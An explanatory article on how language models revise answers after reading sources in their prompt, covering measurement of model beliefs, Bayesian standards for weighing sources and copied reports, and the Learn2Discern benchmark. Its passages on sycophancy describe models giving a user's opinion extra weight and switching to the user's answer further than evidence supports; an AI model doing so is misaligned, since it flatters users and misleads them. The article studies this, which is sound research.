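# Do language models update their beliefs on reliable sources and accurate claims, or on irrelevant cues?

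## What it means for a language model to update a belief

A language model updates a belief when its answer to a question changes after it reads new information. Suppose a user asks what share of a country's households own a car, and the model answers 40%. The user then pastes in a web page that puts the share at 60%, and the model now answers 50%. Researchers measure such changes to find out what causes them. The site's track record on similar figures should strongly affect how much the model changes its answer. Once the model has taken that record into account, the site's fame or the page's confident wording should have little effect.

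### Training and the prompt

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of short units, called tokens, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) shows how this produces an answer, using the question of who directed the film *Fight Club*. The network computes the probabilities, and software picks one token at random according to them, say "David", and adds it to the text. The network then runs again on the longer text, and the next token may be "Fincher".

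A language model's answer can draw on information from its training and from its prompt. During training, developers adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts huge amounts of text well. In the process, the weights come to store a great many facts. The prompt is everything the model is given when it answers, which includes the question, the conversation so far and any documents. The usual terms, which *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) also uses, are parametric knowledge for information from training and contextual knowledge for information from the prompt.

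Ordinary use of a language model does not change its weights. When a model changes its answer partway through a conversation, it does so because the prompt now contains more text, and the change is lost when that text is removed. Experiments on how models weigh sources study this kind of update. Some older work, such as *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021), uses "updating" to mean editing the weights themselves so that a correction holds in every later use.

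The claims in a language model's prompt can come from users stating their opinions, web pages fetched by search tools, databases, the output of programs, or other models' conclusions. The model receives all of them as a sequence of tokens. If it treats a claim from a statistical office differently from one in an anonymous forum post, the difference has to come from the text in the prompt and from what the model learned about such sources in training.

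Developers added search tools partly because a model's parametric knowledge, which it learned in training, goes out of date. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) points out that the retrieved evidence will inevitably contradict this knowledge at times. Clashes like this are called knowledge conflicts. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) uses a common division into three kinds: the prompt may contradict the model's parametric knowledge, two texts in the prompt may contradict each other, or the parametric knowledge may itself be inconsistent, so that the model answers the same question differently when the wording changes.

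Someone who uses an ordinary search engine sees a list of sites and can decide which to trust. A search assistant reads the pages and gives one answer, so the model does much of the weighing out of the user's sight. An agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, also acts on what it has read, so one bad page near the start of its prompt can affect every later step. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) describes the long prompts of such systems as a stream of sentences, each of which may strengthen or weaken a given belief.

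### Belief, prior and posterior

Most experiments follow the pattern of the car example. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) asks a model a question with a numerical answer and records its response. It then tells the model "S said the answer is C. What do you think now?", where S is a website and C is a number, and records the second answer. The first answer is the prior, the second is the posterior, and the change is the update. With a prior of 40, a claim of 60 and a posterior of 50, the update is 10 points, or half the distance to the claim.

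If a researcher asks both questions in one conversation, the prompt for the second question includes the model's first answer, which may affect the second. Jhang avoids this by collecting priors and posteriors in separate calls to the model.

These experiments can leave open whether a model has beliefs in the sense that people do. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, define a model's beliefs as the probabilities it gives when asked, and assume nothing about internal states behind them. The same definition can cover answers given without probabilities. Hase and colleagues defend the word "belief" with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that one could call a raccoon's state a "registration" instead, but would reason about the animal's behaviour in exactly the same way. Keeling and Street are more doubtful. They argue that researchers who speak of a model's confidence generally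 mean it literally, that the evidence for such states is inconclusive, and that the usual measurements might fail to track them even if they exist. Defining beliefs by what a model answers avoids most of these problems, but it leaves out whether the model is convinced of its answers.

A model's answer still has to be somewhat stable to count as a belief in any useful sense. If it flips when the question changes from "Did Fincher direct it?" to "Is it true that Fincher directed it?", a researcher could easily mistake the flip for an update. *Task Matters* (2025) counts an answer as the model's belief only if the model gives it for every variation of the prompt. Hase and colleagues found in 2021 that models with about 100 million parameters, tiny by later standards, scored under 70% for consistency across paraphrases.

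### A scale for updates

When a belief is a probability, the number of percentage points it moves is a poor measure of how strong the evidence was. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 50%, then reads a report that is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, the odds (the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false) should rise from 1 to 4, which is a probability of 80%. A second, independent report of the same strength should raise the odds to 16, or about 94%, so it adds only about 14 percentage points where the first added 30.

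Taking the logarithm of the odds removes the discrepancy:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

On this scale, 50% is 0, 80% is 1.39 and 94% is 2.77, and each report adds 1.39. The same change in probability takes more evidence the closer it is to 0% or 100%. Going from 99% to 99.9% takes slightly more evidence than going from 50% to 90%, and no finite amount of evidence is enough to reach 100%.

### Four ways of reading a belief

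The simplest way to define a model's belief is as the number it gives in answer to a question, as in the car example. This definition suits questions about quantities and lets a researcher measure how far the answer moved and whether it moved towards the truth. However, it leaves out how firmly the model holds the number. If a model answers 40 both before and after it reads the page, a researcher can't tell from the answers whether it had excellent grounds for 40 or ignored the page.

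Researchers try to measure how firmly a model holds a belief by asking it to state a probability, either that a claim is true or that its own answer is correct. Much of the appeal of this method is that it works with any model that can write, but the stated probabilities are coarse. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. For every model, the three most frequent values made up between 78% and 92% of the responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered exactly 100 on 68% of the questions, and was right on only 79% of those. A small update can go undetected if the model gives the same round number before and after it. Jhang also notes that supporting evidence cannot raise a prior of 100%, so the experiment cannot detect whether that evidence had any effect.

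It is also somewhat unclear what a stated probability measures. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence. In a separate step, each model decided whether to pass its answer on to a user or to say "I don't know". The ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right. In four models that answered without reasoning at length first, a right answer received a higher rating than a wrong one only about 51% to 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. If this also holds when models update, a rise in stated confidence from 70% to 90% after a model reads a source may partly reflect a greater readiness to stand by the answer.

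Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, compared the probabilities models stated with the decisions they made in medical diagnosis tasks. Knowing a model's decision as well as its stated probability made it easier to predict the true diagnosis, though only slightly for the strongest models. The stated probabilities therefore left out some of the information the models had.

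The third reading uses the probability of an answer token instead of the model's own report. The researcher asks for "True" or "False" and looks up the probability that the network gives to "True". This can pick up shifts too small to change the written answer. But it is the probability of a word, which is only loosely linked to the claim. Keeling and Street point out that "yes", "sure" and "absolutely" all affirm the same thing, while "probably" falls somewhere between yes and no. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) takes the common shortcut of counting only "Yes" and "No" and rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. The first token can also point to the wrong answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", which would be scored as option A if only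 the first token counted. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities badly misrepresented the answers that instruction-tuned models went on to write.

Token probabilities also depend on all the preceding text, which is a more serious problem for studies of updating. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured the probability that five open models assigned to the exact words of their earlier answers after different prompts. The average was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also asked for a confidence rating but added no evidence. Adding a source's claim to a prompt also changes the surrounding text, so an experiment can isolate the claim's effect on token probability only if it includes a comparison prompt with similar wording. Many providers also withhold token probabilities. For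 models that reason at length before they answer, *From Prompts to Posteriors* instead uses the probabilities the models state.

Finally, a researcher can ask the same question many times and count the answers. If the model answers "David Fincher" in 95 of 100 runs, its confidence is supposedly about 95%. But the count depends on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours the likelier tokens. With two possible answers, temperature divides the log-odds, so shares of 80% and 20% at temperature 1 become about 94% and 6% at temperature 0.5, and 67% and 33% at temperature 2, with no change in the network. Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1 with no tokens excluded as the least arbitrary choice, but they see no guarantee that the resulting shares reflect confidence.

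Asking a model the same question repeatedly may mainly show which answer it would pick. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compared methods on Llama-3.3-70B, using air travel from one airport as the topic. Repeated single answers were concentrated on very few destinations, while a distribution that the model wrote out in a single reply was spread much more widely. The paper also estimates that measuring the rarer destinations reliably through repeated answers would take thousands of calls.

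These faults matter less for comparisons than for absolute levels. An experimenter who changes only the source's name and measures both posteriors the same way can attribute a consistent difference to the name, even if each number is somewhat off. Rounding and ceiling effects can still hide a small difference.

### What should move the answer

In the car example the prior was 40 and the site gave 60. How far the answer should move depends on several facts about the site and the claim:

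- How often the site is right about claims of this kind, which is its reliability. The kind matters. Ashkinaze and colleagues observe that Drugs.com deserves more credence about medicines than about films.
- How the site came by the figure. Ten sites that copy one press release add very little to the press release.
- Whether the publisher gains something if readers accept 60.
- How well 60 fits with other things the model has information about, such as car ownership in earlier years or in neighbouring countries.
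- How good the grounds for 40 were. A rough guess should give way more easily than a figure from many sound sources.

The list leaves out the truth because the model has no direct access to it. Experimenters often do, so if the real share is 58%, they can score a move from 40% towards 60% as an improvement. A model can do well on such a score only to the extent that its own information, including information about the source, allows it to distinguish accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

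A cue is any feature of a message or its presentation that might change the model's answer. Examples include a source's fame, the number of times a statement appears in the prompt, an official tone, placement at the top of the page, and a hint that the user would like the answer to be 60. None of these by itself makes 60 more likely to be correct, but some may be correlated with things that do. Well-known newspapers may be more accurate on average than obscure ones, and the user may have looked the figure up. Atwell and colleagues stress that a user's opinion is evidence, and that a rational agent would give it some weight. On this view, sycophancy is the extra weight a model gives an opinion because it is the user's.

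A model's response to a cue is a fault only when the cue changes its answer more than is justified by what the cue indicates about the truth. Showing that models change their answers more for famous sites doesn't demonstrate this fault unless the experimenter also holds accuracy fixed or works out how much fame indicates about accuracy.

### Two meanings of "normative"

Researchers call a cue of this kind "non-normative", where a norm is a standard of good reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* uses "norm" in this sense when it describes the study of how degrees of belief ought to change in response to evidence.

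In social psychology, *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) separates two reasons why people go along with a group. They may treat the judgments of others as evidence about what is true, which is informational influence, or they may conform to be accepted, which is normative influence.

Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, apply the distinction between normative and informational influence to language models. They tell a model that it prefers to display apples in a meeting room and that other members prefer bananas, then ask it to vote. They test for normative influence by varying whether the ballot is named or anonymous, which has no bearing on which fruit is better. They test for informational influence by adding that the other members have already seen the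 room, with its wall colour and lighting.

The two meanings of "normative" can conflict. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) singles out trials in which a model's private evidence and the public evidence cancel exactly, so the correct posterior is 50%. Siding with the public evidence in these trials is a sign of normative influence in the psychologists' sense, but it departs from the norm in the philosophers' sense.

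## The theoretical standard: how far a report should move a belief

By Bayes' rule, how far a source's claim should move a belief depends on how probable the claim was beforehand and how much more likely the source was to make it if true than if false. The calculation is simplest for a multiple-choice question.

### A source with a known error rate

Suppose a question has four options, A to D, and a reader (a person or a model) gives A a probability of 40%. A source then says that the answer is A. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) calculates what the reader's new probability for A should be, assuming that the source picks the right option with probability r and, when wrong, picks one of the three wrong options at random.

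If A is right, the source says "A" with probability r. If another option is right, the source says "A" only if it makes a mistake, which has probability 1 − r, and the mistake happens to fall on A, which has probability one in three. The ratio of the two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the report favours A:

likelihood ratio = r / ((1 − r) / 3) = 3r / (1 − r)

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this ratio. On the log-odds scale, multiplying becomes adding:

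posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + ln(3r / (1 − r))

For a source that is right 70% of the time, the ratio is 2.1 / 0.3 = 7. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67 by 7 gives posterior odds of 4.67, or a probability of 82%.

| How often the source is right | Likelihood ratio | Shift in log-odds | A prior of 40% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.16 | −1.85 | 10% |
| 25% | 1 | 0 | 40% |
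| 70% | 7 | +1.95 | 82% |
| 95% | 57 | +4.04 | 97% |

A source that is right 25% of the time does no better than a blind guess, so its answer should not change the belief. At 5% it does worse than guessing, so its choice of A should lower belief in A. The correct shifts for the 5% and 95% sources differ by 5.89, so updates should differ greatly when an experimenter varies the stated reliability.

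The other options keep their proportions to one another. If B, C and D started at 30%, 20% and 10%, they fall to about 9%, 6% and 3% after the 70% source's report. The size of the update also depends on the number of options. On a yes-or-no question, a mistaken source always names the one wrong answer, so a report from a 70% source multiplies the odds by only 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.3, which raises 40% to 61%. Difficulty can also change r. A source that is right 70% of the time overall may do much worse on hard questions, where a reader most needs help.

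The prior affects where the belief ends up, but a given report multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the prior. A report worth a factor of 7 lifts a belief from 5% to 27%, and from 90% to 98%. An implausible claim therefore stays fairly improbable even after a decent source makes it, and the reader doesn't need to mark the source down as well. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, make it a condition of rational updating that the prior counts exactly once. On a yes-or-no claim with a prior of 5%, a reader who counted the prior twice would end at about 2% after the same favourable report, lower than before. A reader who gave the prior half its weight would end at about 62%.

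### Sources with typical mistakes

Real sources rarely make mistakes at random. Kawada and Kellis give the example of a calculator that reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the correct answer is 127. A person can easily reach 137 by carrying a 4 instead of a 3, while reaching 138 would require a more unusual mistake. A reader who knows which mistakes a source tends to make should respond to 137 and 138 differently, even though both come from the same source.

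In their general formula, the report shifts the log-odds of the named option against a particular rival by

ln(r / (1 − r)) − ln(m)

where m is the probability that the source, if the rival is right and the source gets it wrong, names this option. If mistakes are random among three options, m is one third and the earlier formula returns.

Suppose people often believe A when the truth is B. When B is right, 90% of the source's mistakes are A, and when C or D is right, only 5% are. The source is still right 70% of the time. Its answer "A" now favours A over B by a factor of only 0.7 / (0.3 × 0.9) = 2.6, but favours A over C by a factor of 47. With the same priors as before, A ends at 77% and B at 22%, whereas B would have ended at 9% if the mistakes were random. A single trust score for the source can't produce this result.

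A source's interests can also shape its mistakes. For yes-or-no reports, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, explain the likelihood ratio with a pregnancy test, where it is the share of pregnant women who test positive divided by the share of other women who do. Similarly, if a car dealer calls 95% of sound cars sound, but also 80% of faulty ones, hearing "sound" should multiply the odds that a car is sound by only 1.2. Hearing the dealer admit a fault should multiply the odds of a fault by 4, because the dealer admits one for 20% of faulty cars and reports one for 5% of sound cars.

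### When the reader does not know the reliability

Most readers have to estimate r. The simplest way is to count how often the source was right before. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts by assuming that every reliability between 0% and 100% is equally likely. After c right and w wrong reports, the result is a Beta(c + 1, w + 1) distribution, a curve over the possible values of r with mean (c + 1) / (c + w + 2). The mean is 50% for a source with no record, 67% after 7 right and 3 wrong reports, and 70% after 70 right and 30 wrong, where the curve is much narrower.

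For one yes-or-no claim, only the mean of the curve matters. Its width matters when the same source reports a second observation on the same question. With the 7–3 record, each observation alone multiplies the odds by 2, but both together multiply them by 3.6 rather than 4, because if the source is less reliable than its record suggests, both observations are more likely to be wrong. With the 70–30 record, this loss almost disappears (5.15 instead of 5.25).

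A reader can also learn about a source from claims that nobody has checked. In an example from Hahn and colleagues, someone says that the Earth is flat. The listener should then consider the idea very slightly more likely and the speaker less reliable. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) gives the equations for this, which come from the philosopher Erik Olsson.

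Suppose a source starts with a Beta(2, 1) curve, which has a mean of 67%, and makes a yes-or-no claim with a prior of 5%. The source's report doubles the odds of the claim, which raises its probability to 9.5%. The source's mean reliability would become 75% if the claim is true, because that adds a right answer to its record, and 50% if the claim is false, because that adds a wrong one. Weighting these by 9.5% and 90.5% gives 52%, so one implausible claim lowers trust in the source from 67% to 52%. A plausible claim, with a prior of 95%, would have raised it to 74%. Sources with long records lose much less trust, and the 70–30 source would lose less than one point over the same implausible claim.

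The lower reliability figure should apply only to what the source says next, not to the claim that reduced trust in it. The update from 5% to 9.5% already uses the right reliability, 67%, so applying the lower figure as well would count the claim's implausibility twice.

Olsson developed his model with Staffan Angere. In an older model, by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a reliable source always reports the truth and an unreliable one reports at random, so a report is at worst uninformative. The Olsson–Angere model also allows sources that are wrong more often than chance, like the 5% source in the table. When such a source makes a claim, that is evidence that the claim is false.

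In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) asked people to rate claims from 0 to 10, such as that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. Participants then rated the claims again after learning that the speaker was, for example, a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. Among 99 participants, reliable speakers raised the ratings by an average of 1.84 points and unreliable speakers lowered them by 0.72. A repeat with 79 people found a rise of 2.23 and a fall of 1.73. The falls fit the Olsson–Angere model better. It is less clear that the falls are rational, since a speaker who knows no medicine is probably closer to a random source than to one that is systematically wrong.

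They also tested how a claim affects trust in the speaker. Among 131 participants, an expected claim raised the speaker's rated reliability by 0.45 points and an unexpected one lowered it by 1.12. A repeat with 79 people confirmed the rise, but the fall was only 0.2 points and the data were inconclusive about whether it was real. In a last experiment, which never mentioned reliability, 416 participants rated a neutral claim 0.64 points higher when the speaker's previous claim had been expected than when it had been unexpected. People therefore seem to judge speakers by their claims without being prompted, although the evidence that unexpected claims lower trust is somewhat mixed.

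Whether readers should trust a source more when it agrees with them depends on how accurate their own beliefs are. Hahn and colleagues simulated agents that received reports about a single claim, with an accuracy of 55%, 66% or 75%. Some agents adjusted their trust according to how well each report fitted their current belief, and others assumed a fixed reliability of 66%. The adjusting agents were hardly more accurate, and they polarised even without contact with each other. Some populations ended with some agents more than 99.9% sure that the claim was true and others just as sure that it was false. Isolated agents with fixed trust never polarised in this way. An adjusting agent that leans the wrong way early on starts to distrust accurate reports, and may end up treating them as evidence for its mistaken belief. Von Sydow and colleagues describe earlier simulations in which adjusting trust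 helped somewhat when the agents began with accurate priors.

For language models, this suggests that judging sources by the plausibility of their claims should work best on topics where the model already has good information. On a topic where training gave it a false belief, the same method would lead the model to distrust the sources that could correct it.

### Copied and independent reports

If two independent sources, each right 70% of the time, both name option A, the reader multiplies the odds of A by 7 twice. A belief of 40% in A rises to 82% after the first report and 97% after the second. The order of the reports makes no difference to a Bayesian reader.

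*Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* treats sources as independent if each one's report may be inaccurate but is not affected by what the others say. Two independent newspapers will often agree if both tend to be right, and their agreement is evidence because they could have disagreed.

Once the first site has reported "A", a second site that reprints it will also report "A", whether A is right or wrong. The second report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the belief should stay at 82%.

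Even partial copying makes a second report much weaker evidence. Suppose the second site reprints the first in half of all cases, and otherwise checks for itself with 70% reliability. If the first site says "A" and A is right, the second also says "A" with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. If A is wrong, the probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, because an independent check has a 10% chance of making the same mistake. The second report therefore multiplies the odds of A by about 1.5. This adds 0.44 to the log-odds, less than a quarter of the 1.95 that a fully independent report adds.

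Mistaking copies for independent reports can produce far too much confidence in a claim. If a single report multiplies the odds of a claim by 7, ten such reports should raise its probability from one in a million to 99.6% when they are independent, but only to seven in a million when nine are copies of the tenth.

Huang and colleagues state this rule in terms of the observations behind each report, and they also train models on it. Two collections of reports that rest on the same observations should produce the same belief, however many summaries and quotations each contains. A new observation should shift the belief by the same amount whether the reader has seen the earlier observations once or eight times.

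A site that republishes only what it has verified does add evidence, because it would have been less likely to reprint a false claim. Collins and colleagues separate the value of a source's endorsement from how faithfully it transmits someone else's evidence. Transmission can fail, for example when a laboratory mixes up two patients' samples, so a second relay of the same test result can help a little by making a transmission error less likely.

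### Judging an update before or after the answer is known

The standard so far depends only on what the reader knows when the report arrives. Many experimenters also know the true answer, and they disagree about whether the standard should use it.

Ashkinaze and colleagues do use it. One of their three axioms of information discernment is that a model should update more when a claim brings it closer to the truth. For numerical answers they calculate

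improvement = |prior − truth| − |claim − truth|

and check whether a model's larger updates go with larger improvements. In the car example, with a prior of 40, a claim of 60 and a true share of 58, the improvement is 18 − 2 = 16 points.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, hold that a model's update should be judged only by the support available at the time. A score based on outcomes would depend on information the model could not have used. It would blame the model for following good evidence to a wrong answer and credit it for accepting a baseless assertion that turned out to be true.

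In the four-option example, suppose the reader's 40% belief in option A is well founded and the source is right 70% of the time. The source will wrongly name A in 6% of cases (0.6 × 0.1) and will name another option when A is right in 12% (0.4 × 0.3). A perfect Bayesian therefore moves its belief in A the wrong way 18% of the time, and anyone who judged its updates one by one would count those as errors.

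The two standards agree much more closely over many questions. Hahn and colleagues cite the result that Bayesian updating minimises the expected squared error of a belief, provided the reader knows how accurate the evidence is. In the example, the expected squared error of the belief in A falls from 0.24 to 0.15, even though 18% of moves are in the wrong direction. A model that updates well should therefore, on average, do well on outcomes.

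The proviso explains why outcomes are still worth measuring. Suppose a model treats a fringe website as 95% reliable and updates exactly as Bayes' rule requires for a 95% source. Its reasoning is consistent, so a test that takes the model's own trust as given would not detect a problem. If the site is really right 30% of the time, the model will be confidently wrong again and again, and only comparing its beliefs with the truth will reveal this. The before-the-fact standard is the right one for judging a single update, but the after-the-fact standard is useful for checking, over many updates, whether the model's priors and its assumptions about sources are sound.

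This check is fair only if the information available could have guided the model. Ashkinaze and colleagues vary the accuracy of claims independently of the reliability of the sites they attribute them to, so they can measure the two effects separately. But within such an experiment, a site's reliability does not predict whether its claim is accurate, so only knowledge of the subject can help the model. The improvement formula also compares the claim with the prior and ignores the posterior. If the true share were 49%, a claim of 60% would count as harmful because it is further off than the prior of 40%, yet a model that moved halfway, to 50%, would be only one point off.

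The model's existing knowledge affects the update through the width of its prior. Suppose its prior for car ownership is a bell curve around 40 with a standard deviation of 5. There is a 70% chance that the site measured the share properly, with an error that also has a standard deviation of 5. Otherwise, its figure is arbitrary, anywhere from 0 to 100. A claim of 50 should then move the model's best estimate to about 44. A claim of 60 should move it only to about 42, and a claim of 90 should hardly move it at all, because a figure is more likely to be arbitrary the further it is from 40. If the prior were much wider, a claim of 60 should move the estimate much further.

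Ashkinaze and colleagues similarly suggest that models which reason better can more accurately judge whether a claim fits their prior knowledge. If a model's priors are accurate, plausible claims are more often true, so the model can favour true claims without access to the answer. But an experimenter who has recorded only "40" cannot tell how wide the prior was, and so cannot calculate how far the model's belief should have moved.

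### A test for cues that should not matter

In 2010 the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and colleagues introduced the term "epistemic vigilance" for the ways people guard against being misinformed by others. They separated vigilance towards the source, which concerns the speaker's competence and honesty, from vigilance towards the content, which concerns how well a message fits what the listener already believes. In the Bayesian calculation, the speaker's competence and honesty determine the likelihood ratio, and the message's fit with the listener's other beliefs determines the prior.

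How far any other feature of a message should move a belief depends on how likely a report with that feature would be if the claim were true and how likely if it were false, given everything else the reader knows. If the two probabilities are equal, the feature should not change the belief. If they differ, the log odds of the claim should shift by the logarithm of their ratio, and any movement beyond that is unjustified.

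In *The Role of Worldview Congruence in Misinformation Correction*, Sanna, Pilditch and Lagnado (2025) told 200 Americans that one prosecutor had accused a politician of taking a bribe and that another later denied it. The participants estimated how likely a reliable prosecutor would be to report bribery if the politician had taken the bribe and if not, and did the same for an unreliable prosecutor. The researchers used these estimates to calculate how far each person's belief should move. People's beliefs generally moved in line with the calculation, though less far, and returned to where they had started after the denial. People trusted the accuser less when the accusation clashed with their politics. The method tests whether people are consistent with their own assumptions, not whether those assumptions are correct.

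Suppose well-known sites are right 75% of the time on four-option questions and obscure ones 65%. A reader who knows only that a site is famous can reasonably use a factor of 9 for its answer, instead of the 5.6 for an obscure site. If the reader knows that a famous site and an obscure one have both long been right 80% of the time, fame should make no further difference.

**Majority opinion.** In Solomon Asch's experiments of the early 1950s, people judged which of several lines matched another in length, after the rest of the group had deliberately given a wrong answer. Many went along with the group at least some of the time. Orticio, Martí and Kidd (2021), in *Beliefs are most swayed by social prevalence under uncertainty*, argue that this can be rational even without any wish to fit in. Suppose everyone picks the right line out of three 99% of the time, and mistakes are random. One other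 person's contrary answer cancels the evidence of one's own judgment. If a second person agrees with the first, their answer becomes 198 times as likely to be right as one's own. On this view, the participants' error was to assume that the others were answering honestly and independently.

Orticio and colleagues then showed 366 people how many of ten survey respondents believed various conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific claims. Participants' own belief rose by an average of 5.4 percentage points when the number was well above what they had expected, and by 0.5 points when it matched their expectations. The rise was larger for people who had been less certain, which the researchers interpret as a sign of rational weighting. Bayes' rule predicts this pattern, since a log-odds shift of 0.5 raises a belief held at 50% to 62%, but one held at 7% only to 11%. But the pattern doesn't show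 that the shift was the right size. For example, if six of the ten respondents believe a conspiracy theory because they all saw the same video, their beliefs together are little more evidence than one respondent's belief.

**Claimed expertise.** A doctor's opinion on a drug is better evidence than a passer-by's, but a prompt contains only the words "I am a doctor". Kawada and Kellis prove that if either kind of source could have written the same text, no reader can tell from the text alone which one did, and anyone who can write it gets whatever trust readers give the label. Suppose experts answer four-option questions correctly 95% of the time, other people do so 40% of the time, and only half of those who claim to be experts are. An answer from someone who claims expertise is then right 67.5% of the time and should multiply the odds on that option by about 6, while a confirmed expert's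 answer should multiply them by 57. The correct weight for a label therefore depends on how easy it is to fake, which is harder in a signed database record than in a forum post.

Shapira and colleagues treat a user's unsupported belief as weak evidence, but its strength depends on the subject, since users are excellent sources on their own symptoms or the contents of their own files. On a difficult exam question with four options, a typical user might be right 40% of the time. Their suggestion then has a likelihood ratio of 2, meaning it should double the odds of the option they name. If a model gives each option 25%, the suggestion should raise the named option to 40%. If a model gives its own answer 97% and the others 1% each, the suggestion should raise the named option only from 1% to 2%, so a model that switches to the user's answer has moved much further than the evidence supports.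 People also insist when they are wrong, so repeating the suggestion more insistently without giving a reason has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

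## An experiment with real news sites and numerical claims

Nobody knows exactly how often a given news site is right about, say, the number of countries in Africa, so we can't calculate how far its claim should move a model's answer. But experimenters can check whether a model updates more for sites with better records and for claims closer to the truth. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested this with their July 2026 benchmark, Learn2Discern. Across 13 models and about 670,000 trials, they found that the size of an update was almost unrelated to the site's reliability. This finding is probably broadly right, but some of their measures can understate how discerning a model is.

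### The questions, the sites and the claims

Learn2Discern has 4,248 questions with numerical answers. A thousand come from each of NumerSense (common sense about numbers), TriviaQA (trivia), the General Social Survey (American public opinion) and the World Bank's statistics on countries. The other 248 are queries that people typed into search engines, and the researchers looked up the answers. They generated new questions from the survey and the World Bank statistics because models may have seen the older question sets in training. One of the new questions is what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973.

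The claims come from 132 real news sites, each with a reliability score between 0 and 1. The scores are from *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023), which compared six expert groups' ratings of news sites. The groups used different criteria but largely agreed on which sites were better. Lin and colleagues filled in missing ratings statistically, then combined all the ratings into one score, using the weighted sum that captures the most variation in them (68%). Reuters scores 1.00, the New York Times 0.86, Fox News 0.53 and Infowars 0.05.

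Ashkinaze and colleagues measured popularity with Open PageRank, which ranks sites by the links to them. They divided sites into three levels of popularity and two of reliability, split at 0.7, and picked 22 sites from each of the six groups. Highly popular sites in the sample are therefore as likely as obscure ones to score below 0.7 on reliability, so the effects of popularity and reliability can be separated.

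The researchers produced each claim by multiplying the true answer by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. Africa has 54 countries, so a site might claim that it has 18, 27, 54, 108 or 162. Infowars was as likely as Reuters to have the right number. The researchers sampled about 11,000 of the 2.8 million possible combinations. In the basic version, the model gave only a number for its prior and another for its posterior. They also tried four longer prompts meant to improve the updates.

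### The axioms and the scores

The experiment rests on three axioms about how a model should respond when a source contradicts it. The researchers attach a score to each.

**Source discernment.** A model should update more for a more reliable source. The score is the correlation between the size of the update, whatever its direction, and the site's reliability:

source discernment = ρ(update, reliability)

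Here ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how well two rankings of all the trials agree, one by the size of the update and the other by the reliability of the site. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

**Truth discernment.** A model should update more when a claim brings it closer to the truth. The score is the correlation between the size of the update and the improvement, which, as in the previous section, is how much closer to the truth the claim is than the prior:

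truth discernment = ρ(update, improvement)

A model that starts with the right answer should keep it when a source contradicts it. **Correct defence** is the share of such trials in which the model does so.

Africa has 54 countries. Suppose a model first says 50, a site with a reliability of 0.86 then claims 108, and the model changes its answer to 60. The update is 10. The improvement is |50 − 54| − |108 − 54| = 4 − 54 = −50, so accepting the claim would have left the model 50 countries further from the truth. To score well on truth discernment, the model should make one of its smallest updates on a trial with such a low improvement. To score well on source discernment, it should make a fairly large update, since the site is reliable. Correct defence doesn't apply, because the model's first answer was wrong.

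The researchers add a second measure for each of the first two axioms, based on pairs of trials with the same question. Reliability propensity is the probability that the more reliable site produced the larger update, in pairs with the same multiplier but different sites. Truth propensity is the probability that the claim with the higher improvement produced the larger update, in pairs with similarly reliable sites. A tie counts as half, so a model that ignores the difference between the sites or claims scores 0.5.

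### Whether users want this

Ashkinaze and colleagues asked 299 American chatbot users, recruited to match the population in age and sex, whether they agreed with the axioms. Each participant read the axioms in plain language with an example, then rated them from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). The average rating was 8.1 for source discernment, 7.9 for truth discernment and 7.6 for correct defence. Between 84% and 96% of participants chose a rating above the midpoint. Depending on the axiom, 74% to 88% expected to trust a chatbot less if it broke the axiom, and 76% to 86% expected to use it less.

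The source discernment figures come from only 144 people because the researchers repeated the survey after finding a small inconsistency in the wording of that example. The first 155 participants had given nearly the same answers.

The survey is good evidence that people like these principles, and the researchers conclude from it that the benchmark measures something users care about. But the survey can't show that the principles are the right standard for an update. Participants learned from the examples which answer was true, information the model doesn't have, and few people would want a chatbot to abandon an answer they know is correct. The survey also covered the principles rather than the formulas, which may not capture them.

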